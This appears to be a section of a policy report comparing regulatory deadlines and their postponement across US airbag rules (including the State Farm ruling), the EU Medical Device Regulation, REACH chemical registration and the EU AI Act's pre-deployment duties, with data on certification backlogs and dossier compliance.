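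The insurer State Farm and an insurers' association sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in June 1983. The car manufacturers' association had argued that courts should review a repeal as lightly as a refusal to regulate. White rejected this because a repeal reverses the agency's own earlier judgement. An agency that withdraws a safety rule must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. It will normally lose if it:

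- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- ignored an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence;
- reached a decision too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view.

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to consider requiring airbags alone. Even if detachable belts were useless, that was a reason to disallow the belts, and the agency still believed airbags worked.

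Five of the nine justices also found that NHTSA had dismissed detachable automatic belts too quickly. Drivers of Volkswagen Rabbits with ordinary belts wore them 34 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for those with automatic belts. NHTSA replied that the Rabbits had interlocks and untypical buyers, and the majority accepted that it could doubt the comparison. But many people went without belts because they forgot to fasten them, and the agency had not considered that an ordinary belt must be fastened on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, works until someone detaches it again.

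Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the other four, thought the agency's explanation about the belts was adequate. He linked the agency's change of view to the election of a president from another party, which he called a perfectly reasonable basis for reappraising costs and benefits within the limits set by Congress.

*State Farm* protects a rule better against repeal than against delay. In two footnotes, White wrote that NHTSA could lawfully have suspended the requirement, or moved its date, while it studied the alternatives. Manufacturers also gained several years even though the government lost the case. In August 1982 the appeals court set a compliance date of September 1983 and asked whether it was achievable. NHTSA, relying on what manufacturers told it, replied that compliance was not practicable before September 1985.

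The ruling does not bind a legislature, because its test comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs decisions by federal agencies. Congress can change a statute without compiling evidence or explaining why. The change must respect the Constitution, but courts presume that it does. Congress banned the interlock without showing that the device failed to save lives, and it could have abolished the automatic-restraint requirement the same way.

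### The escape clause and the 1991 statute

In July 1984, *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole* (Dole, 1984) announced a new phase-in. Automatic restraints had to be in 10 percent of cars built from September 1986, 25 percent a year later, 40 percent the year after that, and all cars from September 1989. The government would rescind the requirement if states with two-thirds of the US population had passed laws requiring seat belt use by 1 April 1989. To encourage airbags during the phase-in, the rule counted a car as one and a half cars if it protected its driver with something other than an automatic belt.

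The Department of Transportation's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) justified the clause by arguing that well-enforced belt laws would save the most lives soonest, at almost no extra cost. NHTSA's own *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) only partly supported this claim. It estimated that laws covering two-thirds of the population would prevent between 1,900 and 5,030 deaths a year. Airbags in all cars would prevent between 4,410 and 8,960 if one person in eight also wore a lap belt. Automatic belts that only 20 percent of people used would prevent fewer than 1,000. The escape clause was therefore worthwhile if manufacturers would otherwise have fitted belts that people detached, but probably not if they would have fitted airbags.

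The clause also let state legislatures cancel a federal safety duty, and it gave carmakers a reason to lobby for belt laws. Opponents called it a "trap door" and challenged it in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance v. Dole*, but the rule survived. A state law had to meet federal conditions to count towards the two-thirds, and some states passed weak laws. Missouri's, for example, set a penalty of $5, according to course notes by LSU Law. Too few states had qualifying laws by the deadline, and the full requirement took effect in September 1989.

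Consumer demand then led carmakers to adopt airbags, which two decades of rulemaking had failed to do. Buyers believed airbags were safer than automatic belts, and in the early 1990s, Albaum writes, carmakers that had opposed the requirement found that driver airbags helped sell cars. In December 1991 Congress passed the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act, a transport funding law that required driver and front-passenger airbags in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks from September 1998. The law prevented NHTSA from withdrawing the requirement on its own authority and manufacturers from choosing automatic belts instead. It met much less resistance than earlier rules because the industry had already begun to switch to airbags.

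### Forecasts and results

The 1977 forecast was that automatic restraints would prevent over 100,000 serious injuries and about 12,000 (White) or 9,000 (Wright) deaths a year. It was based on limited experience from the road and more than 2,000 crash tests of airbags, including 188 with human volunteers and a handful with cadavers and baboons. More people had died in frontal crashes of airbag cars than expected from the tests, but the court thought the sample was too small to discredit the forecast.

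By 1984 NHTSA had more accident data and published ranges. A short calculation reproduces its results for automatic belts:

deaths prevented = deaths if nobody wore a belt × (future use × future effectiveness − present use × present effectiveness)

The department projected 24,500 front-seat deaths for 1990. If 12.5 percent of people wore belts, and belts cut the risk of death by 40 percent, then belt use would prevent 5 percent of deaths, and about 25,800 people would have died with no belts at all. If 70 percent of people kept their automatic belts attached, and these were 35 percent effective, the gain would be 25,800 × (0.245 − 0.05), or about 5,030 lives a year. If only 20 percent kept them attached, the gain would fall to about 520. Nearly all of this tenfold difference comes from a guess about how many people would keep their belts attached, so two administrations could read the same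 engineering evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

In 1984 NHTSA expected an airbag alone to cut an occupant's risk of death by 20 to 40 percent, but its later studies of real crashes put the figure for an unbelted driver at about 14 percent. For a belted driver, the airbag removed about 11 percent of the remaining risk, close to what the agency had predicted. NHTSA credited frontal airbags with saving about 2,800 lives in 2017, and seat belts with about 15,000. The airbag figure is not directly comparable with the 1984 forecasts, because by 2017 about nine in ten people wore belts.

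Based on the measured effects, airbags would have saved something like 3,000 lives over the life of each model year's cars, at the belt use of the early 1980s. The delay caused that loss only if manufacturers would otherwise have fitted airbags. In 1981 they planned to put detachable belts in nearly all their cars, and with those belts the rule could have saved a few hundred lives or several thousand.

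The industry was right that airbags would cost more than the government first claimed. The estimate rose from $112 a car in 1977 to $320 in 1984, plus $44 in extra fuel, though general inflation explains part of the rise. NHTSA found that lower insurance premiums would offset only $76 to $158 of this cost over the car's life, but that comparison didn't count the lost productivity and suffering that airbags would prevent.

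Carmakers had also argued in 1972 that the government should get people to wear belts instead. The record before the court suggested that neither laws nor devices would raise belt use above 60 percent. Belt use eventually rose far above that, and belts saved many more lives than airbags. Carmakers deserve only part of the credit for this prediction, because the threat of compulsory airbags gave them a reason to support the belt laws.

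For a long time, warnings about reliability seemed less justified. Critics feared that airbags would inflate without a crash and make drivers lose control. By 1979, three airbags had inflated this way on the road, none causing a collision or an injury. Critics also worried about the chemical that generates the gas. That danger seemed remote until the 2000s, when inflators that the Japanese company Takata made with a different chemical began to rupture and kill people.

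The objection that airbags could harm children was correct, and the government knew of it from the beginning. In 1972 one airbag developer expected to solve the problem of a child standing near the dashboard "in the near future." In 1979 Wright accepted that a gentler initial inflation would move a child in that position out of danger. But passenger airbags later killed children and small adults in crashes they should have survived. By 2008 NHTSA had attributed nearly 300 deaths in low-speed crashes to inflating airbags, and most of the dead were children.

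The test method contributed to these deaths. After the *Chrysler* ruling, NHTSA specified a dummy the size of an average man, and the test required the airbag to stop the dummy without a belt at 30 miles per hour. An airbag that inflated hard enough to pass could break the neck of a child sitting close to it. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) required airbags that posed less risk to small women and young children, and added dummies of their size to the tests.

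## The EU Medical Device Regulation, 2017 to 2028

Unlike the US car emission limits and airbag rules, the EU's Medical Device Regulation depends on private auditors, and there were too few when they were needed. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, adopted the law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), on 5 April 2017. It was due to apply from 26 May 2020, but lawmakers delayed this by a year for new devices. Devices already on sale under older rules originally needed new certificates by May 2024. Most now have until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk.

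The regulation replaced directives from the 1990s that had let some dangerous products reach patients. For years the French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved, harming thousands of women. Some metal-on-metal hip replacements and gynaecological meshes also had safety problems. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) attributes these failures partly to a lack of clinical data for some devices and poor oversight of notified bodies.

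### Checks before sale

The regulation has four main risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Sticking plasters are in class I, and pacemakers and hip replacements are in class III, the highest. Article 52, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, requires manufacturers to assess a device's conformity before they place it on the market. Makers of most class I devices can do this alone. Higher classes, and class I devices that are sterile or take measurements, need a notified body. The usual procedure has six steps:

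1. The manufacturer sets up a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, making and monitoring its devices. It also compiles technical documentation, including clinical evidence.
2. It applies to a notified body whose designation covers that type of device. If the body accepts, the two sign a written agreement.
3. The body audits the quality management system.
4. The body examines the technical documentation for every class III device and most class IIb implants, and for a sample of other devices.
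5. If the device passes, the body issues a certificate valid for up to five years. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.
6. The body returns for regular surveillance audits.

The regulation required notified bodies to obtain a new designation, on stricter terms than before. It also gave them more work. For example, makers of custom-made class III implants, who had not needed a notified body under the directives, now needed one.

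### The pandemic deferral of 2020

On 3 April 2020, less than eight weeks before the regulation was due to apply, the Commission proposed a one-year delay. Parliament and the Council agreed, and the amendment was law by 24 April, according to European Sources Online. The recitals of *Amending Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on medical devices* (2020) explain that health systems urgently needed masks, gloves and intensive care equipment, and that authorities, hospitals and companies were very unlikely to be able to apply such a complex law on time. In *Medical Devices Regulation* (2020), the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe welcomed the delay.

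The same amendment brought forward to April 2020 the Commission's power to extend national exemptions to the whole EU. National authorities could already use these exemptions to let a specific device onto the market without the normal assessment if public health required it.

The amendment kept May 2024 as the end date for older devices, so the time between the regulation's start and that date shrank from four years to three. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, notified bodies had issued only 340 new certificates, according to the *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, which surveys these bodies for the Commission.

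### The conditional extension of 2023

On 6 January 2023, the Commission put forward a longer extension in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), and Parliament approved it within six weeks. The extension was needed, according to the recitals of *Amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746 as regards the transitional provisions* (2023), because notified bodies still lacked capacity and many manufacturers, especially smaller ones, were not ready. The pandemic was no longer the main reason for delay.

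A manufacturer could go on selling an older device only if:

- the device still complied with the old directives;
- its design and purpose had not changed significantly;
- it posed no unacceptable risk to health or safety;
- the manufacturer had a quality management system that met the new law by 26 May 2024;
- the manufacturer had applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and signed an agreement with it by 26 September 2024.

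The old deadline for having a certificate became the deadline for applying for one. The extension also revived some expired certificates, provided the manufacturer had signed an agreement before the expiry date or a national authority had allowed an exception. It removed a limit on selling old stock, which would have taken effect in May 2025.

Lawmakers gave riskier devices less extra time. The table shows the dates for each group.

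| Devices | First date | Latest date | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New devices | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2021 | 1 year |
| Older class III devices and most class IIb implants | 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2027 | 3 years 7 months |
| Other older class IIb devices, class IIa, and sterile or measuring class I | 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2028 | 4 years 7 months |
| Older devices that need a notified body only under the new law | 26 May 2024, as the law stood in 2020 | 31 December 2028 | At least 4 years 7 months |
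| Custom-made class III implants | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2026 | 6 years |

The dates in 2027 and 2028 are still ahead, so the delay could grow. For custom-made implants, the duty to have a certificate applied from May 2021 until lawmakers lifted it in 2023. Manufacturers of older devices have had to follow the new rules on reporting incidents and monitoring devices in use since May 2021, because the deferral did not cover those duties.

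Diagnostic tests, such as those for HIV, come under a parallel law, Regulation (EU) 2017/746, which began to apply in May 2022. Most tests had not needed a notified body before. Lawmakers extended the transition for older tests in January 2022, citing the pandemic. They agreed a further extension in 2024, which the European Parliament (2024) approved that April. The deadline is now the end of 2027 for the highest-risk tests (class D), the end of 2028 for class C, and the end of 2029 for class B and sterile class A. For tests first due to comply in May 2022, the delay ranges from 5 years 7 months to 7 years 7 months.

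### Few assessors and incomplete files

The number of notified bodies grew by about a third in three years. The table gives running totals from the Austrian institute's surveys. The figures for notified bodies include those designated under either law, but the figures for applications and certificates cover only medical devices.

| Date | Notified bodies | Applications filed | Certificates issued |
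|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 45 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| June 2024 | 50 | 25,987 | 8,900 |
| February 2025 | 51 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The difference between applications and certificates does not show how many devices are waiting, because one application can lead to several certificates and many applications concern changes to devices that are already certified. Some notified bodies also changed how they count.

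Adding notified bodies has not clearly increased the number of certificates issued each year. On the institute's figures, notified bodies issued about 5,200 certificates in the year to February 2025 and 5,800 in the year after. Team-NB is an association of notified bodies whose members issue about four-fifths of certificates. Its *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) reports that the number they issued fell from about 4,800 in 2024 to 4,300 in 2025.

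Certification is slow. As of February 2026, 62 percent of notified bodies that had certified a quality management system took 13 to 18 months from the signed agreement. When the body also had to certify the product, 51 percent took 13 to 18 months and 41 percent took longer. Devices that contain a medicine need a further consultation. Manufacturers had filed 1,175 applications for these devices, and notified bodies had issued 387 certificates.

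Manufacturers account for 58 percent of that time on average and notified bodies for 42 percent, according to *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025), a summary by the Portuguese institute IPN. At those shares, an 18-month assessment would still take about 14 months if the notified body worked twice as fast.

Incomplete submissions are part of the problem. In February 2026, only 14 of 52 notified bodies reported that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Incompleteness made up a quarter of the reasons notified bodies gave for refusing applications, while their own lack of resources made up 6 percent. The 6 percent figure understates the shortage of assessors, because an overloaded body can accept an application and leave it waiting.

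Many manufacturers had also started late. At the speeds reported in 2026, a manufacturer had to sign an agreement with a notified body by some point between November 2022 and April 2023 to have a certificate by May 2024. Manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications by October 2022, before the Commission proposed the extension, and filed almost 18,000 more by June 2024. Some of the later applications were for new devices or changes, and some manufacturers may have struggled to find a notified body that would accept them. But even many more assessors could not have certified devices whose makers had not yet applied. Similarly, more evaluators for AI models might not prevent delays if developers apply late.

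### The threat of shortages

Manufacturers cannot lawfully sell a device that lacks a required certificate. If lawmakers had kept the 2024 date, hospitals could have lost many products at once. Doctors and patients would have noticed immediately and could have blamed the lawmakers. The harm from an extension was harder to see because patients would go on receiving devices approved under weaker rules, and nobody could know in advance which would fail.

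A halt to device sales would have hurt patients, whom the regulation was meant to protect, so even lawmakers who cared most about safety had a reason to vote for delay. In the dispute over the 1975 car emission limits, the feared halt to sales would mainly have hurt workers and the economy.

As with the carmakers, each late manufacturer strengthened the others' case for postponement. Lawmakers could have let one unprepared company lose its market without leaving hospitals short of devices, but they could not let a large part of the industry do so.

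It is hard to judge how large the shortage would have been. The recitals of the 2023 extension refer to warnings from healthcare professionals and a possible public health crisis, but give no estimate of how many devices were at risk. Parliament declared in October 2024 that problems in applying the law had already caused shortages. More than half of device companies in the EU have cut their product ranges, according to a consultancy study described in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026). But a company may drop a device because the certificate costs more than the device earns, in which case an extension only delays the withdrawal. Nor does dropping a device cause a shortage if hospitals can buy a good substitute.

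Lawmakers could have relied on exceptions for individual devices, since national authorities could already allow an uncertified device to stay on sale in the interest of public health. This would have protected essential products and let other certificates lapse, but authorities would have had to review a very large number of devices within months. They also lacked good information about which devices hospitals could not replace. The 2024 amendment required manufacturers to give notice before interrupting or stopping supply, and in 2025 the Commission proposed that the European Medicines Agency keep a list of critical devices. If lawmakers had had such a list in 2023, they could have limited the extension to the devices on it.

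### Whether the conditions worked

The conditions persuaded manufacturers to apply. They filed about 670 applications a month in the six months to February 2024, about 1,450 a month between February and June, around the May deadline, and about 270 a month in the first half of 2025. Manufacturers and notified bodies signed about 365 agreements a month before February 2024, 675 a month from then until October, and 215 a month in the first half of 2025.

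Manufacturers had good reason to believe that regulators would enforce these deadlines. Applying for certification costs far less than completing it, so most companies could meet the condition, and regulators could realistically bar the few that did not. The US emission law's penalty for each uncertified car had not been credible in this way.

The conditions did much less to speed up certification. After September 2024, manufacturers had no deadline for submitting a complete file or passing an audit until the certificate was due. The quality of submissions barely changed over the period. In October 2022, 10 of 32 notified bodies reported that most submissions were complete, compared with 5 of 38 in March 2023 and 14 of 52 in February 2026. Notified bodies issued more certificates after the extension, but new bodies and applications already under way could explain much of the increase.

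The extension also disadvantaged companies that had complied early. Notified bodies had issued about 5,600 certificates by October 2023. Because certificates last at most five years, these companies must renew them by late 2028, when a slower competitor may be getting its first. Early compliers kept one advantage, which was that they could significantly change a device's design while manufacturers relying on the extension could not. That restriction matters most for devices that improve quickly and gives makers of stable products little reason to comply sooner.

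Interim deadlines might have worked better. Lawmakers could, for instance, have required a complete file by the end of 2025 and withdrawn the extension from companies that missed that deadline. They could also have lengthened the validity of certificates for companies that complied early.

### Patient safety and the manufacturers' reply

The patient-safety case against extension is that lawmakers had already judged the old checks inadequate. In December 2027, a patient could still receive a hip implant that no notified body had assessed under the regulation, which was adopted more than ten years earlier. The implant might then stay in the patient's body for many years after the deadline. Because old stock can be sold without a time limit, other patients could receive such implants even later. Repeated extensions also give manufacturers reason to expect another.

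Manufacturers reply that a missing certificate does not mean a device is dangerous. Many older devices have been in use for years, and patients may be worse off if their doctors can no longer get them. Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up* (2026), a law firm's account, lists the industry's main complaints: the law gave older devices no permanent exemption, notified bodies were scarce, and strict rules came without clear guidance.

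The scandals that led to the law support part of each argument. Poly Implant Prothèse used a different material from the one its notified body had approved, so a stricter review of its documents might not have exposed the fraud. Better surveillance might have. The extension did not postpone the new monitoring rules, and it required the newly contracted notified body to take over surveillance of older devices by September 2024. The hip replacements and meshes are stronger evidence against delay, because some devices had reached patients with too little clinical data and the extension postpones the review that could find such gaps.

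### The reform proposed in 2025

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed changing the duties themselves. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), the proposal would:

- put some software, reusable surgical instruments and active implants in lower risk classes;
- replace fixed five-year certificates with continuing reviews that depend on risk;
- reduce surveillance audits to one every two years and allow remote audits as a routine;
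- let manufacturers rely more on published studies and on laboratory or computer tests.

Some of these changes would address the shortage by reducing the auditors' workload, whereas the extensions had only allowed more time. The same changes would also reduce independent scrutiny. Team-NB (2026) set up a task force on keeping preventive safeguards in the law, though its members earn fees from the audits the reform would cut. In May 2026 the Commission separately adopted rules to make notified bodies' assessments more consistent, according to I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update* (2026).

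Parliament broadly supports the reform. Its lead negotiator's draft report of 1 July 2026 contained more than 130 amendments. Some would simplify the rules further, while others would restore duties that the Commission wanted to remove (Mondaq, *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?*, 2026). The public health committee approved its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions (Calea Europeană, *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*). The committee insisted that patient safety standards must not fall, and backed removing duplicate requirements for devices that use AI, which the AI Act also covers.

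The committee expected the full Parliament to vote between 14 and 17 December and then negotiate with the Council. If the reform takes effect before the end of 2028, some manufacturers that waited will face a lighter assessment than competitors that complied on time.

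## EU chemicals registration, a pre-market duty that kept its dates

Before it postponed its medical device rules, the EU had set three deadlines for companies to register chemicals and kept all of them. *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), bars companies from making or selling a substance in the EU unless they have registered it, under the heading "No data, no market." The duty applies to companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year.

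To register a substance, a company sends the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier that identifies the substance, describes its uses and summarises the evidence on its hazards. At ten tonnes a year or more, the company must also assess the risks and write a safety report.

### The three deadlines

From June 2008, companies had to register a new substance before they could sell it. They had longer to register substances already on the market if they told ECHA by the end of November 2008 that they intended to do so, a step called pre-registration. Lawmakers set the earliest deadlines for the highest-volume and most hazardous of these substances.

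The dates set in 2006 did not move. The figures below are counts of completed registrations taken about three months after each deadline, from ECHA (2011), *REACH 2013* (ECHA, 2013) and *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (ECHA, 2018).

| Last day to file | Existing substances covered, by yearly volume per company | Dossiers filed | Registrations completed | Substances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more; 100 tonnes if very toxic to aquatic life; 1 tonne if known or presumed to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm | 20,723 | 20,175 | 3,483 |
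| 31 May 2013 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 9,084 | 9,030 | 2,998 |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 to 100 tonnes | 33,363 | 32,515 | 10,708 |

Croatian companies had a separate deadline of July 2014 because their country joined the EU only in 2013. Ten of them registered 60 substances.

*Registration post 2018* (Braunschweiler, 2018) reports that by the summer of 2018 ECHA held 88,319 registrations for 21,551 substances, including new ones. ECHA had forecast a similar number of registrations, about 90,000, but more substances, 30,000, according to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as REACH passes final milestone* (2018). Enforcing the deadlines may have pushed some substances off the market. ECHA (2011) found that 30 percent of the substances companies had planned to register in 2010, about 1,500, had not been registered by the deadline. In 2013 the share was again 30 percent, or 933 substances,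 but companies also registered 828 that they had not mentioned in ECHA's surveys. The surveys were evidently a poor guide to companies' plans, so the gaps do not measure how many substances disappeared.

### What made it possible to file on time

Companies had almost four years to prepare for the first deadline and more than eleven for the last. Companies with fewer resources also generally had later deadlines. Large companies made about 86 percent of the 2010 registrations, according to Premium Beauty News, while most small firms handled smaller volumes and had until 2018. By then ECHA had processed two rounds of dossiers.

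REACH required less data for smaller volumes. Below ten tonnes a year, an existing substance that met neither of the law's two criteria for concern needed little more than data on its physical and chemical properties. From 100 tonnes a year, companies did not have to finish the slowest and most expensive studies before the deadline. They could submit proposals for these tests and run them later if ECHA agreed. The 2013 dossiers contained 770 such proposals, of which 563 involved animals.

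Companies that register the same substance must normally file together. One of them, the lead registrant, submits the hazard data for the whole group, and each member adds details of its own production and uses. A company may file its data separately if joint filing would be disproportionately expensive or would reveal commercial secrets, or if it disagrees with the lead's choice of data. In 2013 the average joint submission involved about four companies, so each would pay about €26,000 towards a study costing €100,000 if they split the bill equally. Small firms could use larger firms' data for what EUbusiness calls a fair price. If the lead failed to submit a proper dossier, the other members could not complete their registrations.

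The most important feature was probably the check that followed, in which ECHA confirms that each required element is present and that the company has paid the fee. The law expressly excludes the quality and adequacy of the data from this check. ECHA has three weeks to object, but for dossiers that arrive in the two months before the deadline, it has until three months after the deadline. If it does not object, the company may go on selling. Delays at ECHA therefore could not halt sales of existing chemicals, whereas a manufacturer waiting for a notified body has no certificate until that body decides.

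This mattered because about three-quarters of the 2010 dossiers (15,366) arrived in the final two months before the deadline. ECHA finished checking them on time at the end of February 2011 and by early March had rejected only 26.

All dossiers went to one agency, ECHA, so companies did not have to find an assessor willing to take them on. But ECHA was not fully prepared in 2008. Its guidance was late, and so was its tool for pre-registering many substances at once, which was used for about 70 percent of pre-registrations. Delays in regulators' guidance became a main argument for postponing other EU laws in later years, but they did not change the dates of this one.

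### What industry asked for and what it got

Industry won a large concession before any date became law. The Commission first planned to require testing of substances made in quantities of one tonne or more, but its proposal raised the threshold to ten tonnes. This reduced the number of chemicals to be tested from about 30,000 to 10,000, according to Process Engineering's *REACH proposals do not suit industry*, and the Commission estimated that it cut the cost to industry by 82 percent, to €2.3 billion over 11 years. Environmental groups complained that the Commission had weakened the plan. The concession made the later deadlines easier to meet, so counting only postponements would understate what industry gained.

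In October 2008 the Chemical Business Association, a British trade group, asked the Commission for six more weeks of pre-registration because ECHA's IT system was unreliable, according to European Rubber Journal's *UK federation calls for extension to REACH pre-registration* (2008). Perfumer & Flavorist's *No Extension for REACH Pre-registration* reports that Geert Dancet, who ran ECHA, had already explained that an extension would require an amendment to the regulation. Neither he nor the Commission could grant more time on their own authority, a power the US car emissions law gave the head of the EPA.

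Chemistry World's *Chemicals at risk of being removed from market* describes growing fears in early 2010 that many companies would miss the November deadline and disrupt supply chains. In response, the Commission, ECHA and six industry associations formed the Directors' Contact Group, a committee of senior officials and industry representatives, to solve problems before the deadline. By October, Annys (2010) noted "a lot of panic" in *The impact of REACH implementation in downstream industries*, but neither ECHA nor the industry association Cefic could substantiate it, and he saw no sign that companies would miss the deadline.

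The group offered help case by case. A company could apply if, for example, it could not obtain basic test data in time, had changed its legal identity or depended on a lead registrant that had failed to file properly. It had to contact ECHA well before the deadline and explain what it had done to comply, according to ECHA (2010) and European Rubber Journal's *EChA to support registration delays in exceptional cases* (2010). ECHA would then either use its discretion or give the company a way to show good faith. The company still had to submit a dossier by the deadline but could supply the missing parts later.

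Before the 2018 deadline, the Directors' Contact Group worried that small firms registering for the first time might drop substances that supply chains needed, so it revived four of its earlier solutions. Bergeson & Campbell's *REACH 2018* (2018), a law firm's note, explains that companies could get an extension to complete their dossiers if they had started laboratory tests by 31 March. Companies applied for relief 672 times, nearly always because test data were not ready, and ECHA accepted 576 of the applications. It granted extensions in 477 cases, about 1.4 percent of the dossiers filed.

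These extensions were deferrals, even though the general deadline did not slip. They were harder to exploit than a later deadline for everyone, because each applicant had to show that it had begun work. A company that had done nothing could not benefit from its competitors' lack of preparation, whereas some medical device makers did.

### What the dossiers contained

The main criticism of REACH is that companies met the deadlines partly by submitting inadequate dossiers. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015), a study by researchers at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), examined 1,814 dossiers for substances made or imported at 1,000 tonnes or more. It checked whether companies had supplied the required information on, for example, genetic damage, reproductive harm and breakdown in the environment. It found deficiencies in 58 percent of dossiers,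 often because the company had tested a different material from the one it registered or had not followed the prescribed test method. Only one dossier met every requirement. The researchers could not reach a conclusion on the other 42 percent, mostly because the company had used data on a similar chemical or argued that a test was unnecessary.

A dossier counts as deficient if it fails on a single point, and most of the deficient ones failed on one or two, so the 58 percent figure does not mean that more than half the data were bad. If a dossier had eight requirements and an independent 10 percent chance of failing each one, it would have a 57 percent chance of failing at least one.

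BfR (2018) therefore gives a better measure of the data themselves. It covers more than 3,800 dossiers and averages the results across the requirements. At 1,000 tonnes or more, 31 percent of the entries complied and 32 percent did not. Between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, 44 percent complied and 19 percent did not. About 37 percent in each group remained undecided. In the final figures for the 100 to 1,000 tonne group, the undecided share fell to 31 percent and the non-compliant share rose to 24 percent (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020, *REACH Compliance*). The true failure rate is probably higher, since some undecided entries are likely to be inadequate.

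ECHA's own results looked worse. Its director of evaluation reports in BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations* that by the end of 2013 the agency had checked over 1,000 dossiers from the first deadline in depth and found 69 percent non-compliant. ECHA had not chosen most of the dossiers it checked at random, so the figure cannot be taken as the rate for all dossiers.

Companies had a partial defence, because REACH required them to avoid tests on vertebrate animals wherever possible, and legislators had strengthened that requirement while negotiating the law. The *REACH Evaluation Joint Action Plan*, which ECHA and the Commission drew up in 2019, accepts this as one reason why companies proposed fewer tests and offered more substitutes for them than expected. But it also finds that companies very often failed to give a solid scientific justification for the substitutes. A missing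 study leaves employers and other users without information they may need to handle a chemical safely, although it does not prove that the chemical is dangerous.

The law provided for a deeper check by ECHA after registration, but required it for only 5 percent of dossiers in each volume band. Legislators had expected these checks and national penalties to be enough. Companies also had little incentive to correct a dossier once they had a registration number. Maria Krautzberger, then president of the German Environment Agency, called for more checks and for ECHA to refuse incomplete registrations.

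In April 2020, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* raised the minimum share of registrations that ECHA must check from 5 to 20 percent. ECHA had until the end of 2023 to reach that share for substances registered at 100 tonnes or more, and has until the end of 2027 for smaller volumes. The European Commission chose 20 percent partly because it thought ECHA could meet it with existing resources. A separate regulation later that year specified when companies must update their dossiers. According to the National Law Review, ECHA announced in 2024 that it had met its target, having checked about 15,000 registrations since 2009, or 21 percent of full registrations.

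### Filing compared with passing

ECHA could not have checked every dossier in depth and kept the 2010 date without far more staff. In 2023 it checked about 1,750 registrations in depth. At that rate, the 20,723 dossiers from the first deadline alone would have taken about 12 years. If companies had needed ECHA to approve their data before they could continue selling, legislators would probably have had to either postpone the deadline or halt the sale of widely used chemicals.

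Makers of older medical devices originally had seven years to obtain certificates, and lawmakers still gave them an extension. The first group of chemicals had less than four years, so a long lead time does not explain why REACH kept its dates. REACH combined several helpful features from the beginning, and it is impossible to tell from its record how much each contributed. One of them, cost-sharing, would have helped less in an industry where each company makes its own design.

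The medical device law's May 2024 deadline is a closer comparison, since it held once lawmakers required only an application by that date. In both laws, lawmakers could keep a deadline when companies only had to file something, because filing did not depend on an assessor's verdict.

Some US state AI laws also require developers to file documents, and those duties should be easier to start on time than a requirement that a model pass an independent test. But an authority that only confirms receipt may collect poor reports for years before anyone notices. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by deciding at the outset what share of reports the authority must examine in depth, and by when. EU legislators set that share too low in 2006, and the Commission raised it only after the last registration deadline had passed.

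## The EU AI Act: high-risk rules postponed, model rules kept

In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council postponed the AI Act's pre-deployment duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months. They did not change the dates for the Act's other group of pre-deployment duties, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk.

### Before a high-risk system goes on sale

Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses that make a system high-risk, and Annex I lists the product laws whose safety parts count. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants falls under Annex III. Before it sells the software, it must:

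- identify and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- check that its training data are relevant and representative enough for the purpose;
- write technical documentation and instructions, and build in automatic logs;
- design the software so that a person can oversee and overrule it;
- test its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- set up a quality management system;
- complete a conformity assessment and register the software in an EU database.

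The Act states most of these duties in general terms. For instance, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. Harmonised standards were supposed to supply the detail. Without them, the company can still comply, but it must decide for itself how much testing is enough and defend that decision to an authority.

Outside assessors play a smaller role here than for medical devices. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can need assessment by an outside body, called a notified body. The company with the job software does its own assessment. AI in a regulated product generally goes through the assessment the product law already requires.

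### Before a frontier model is released

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The systemic risks include those from a model's development as well as its release and use, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024).

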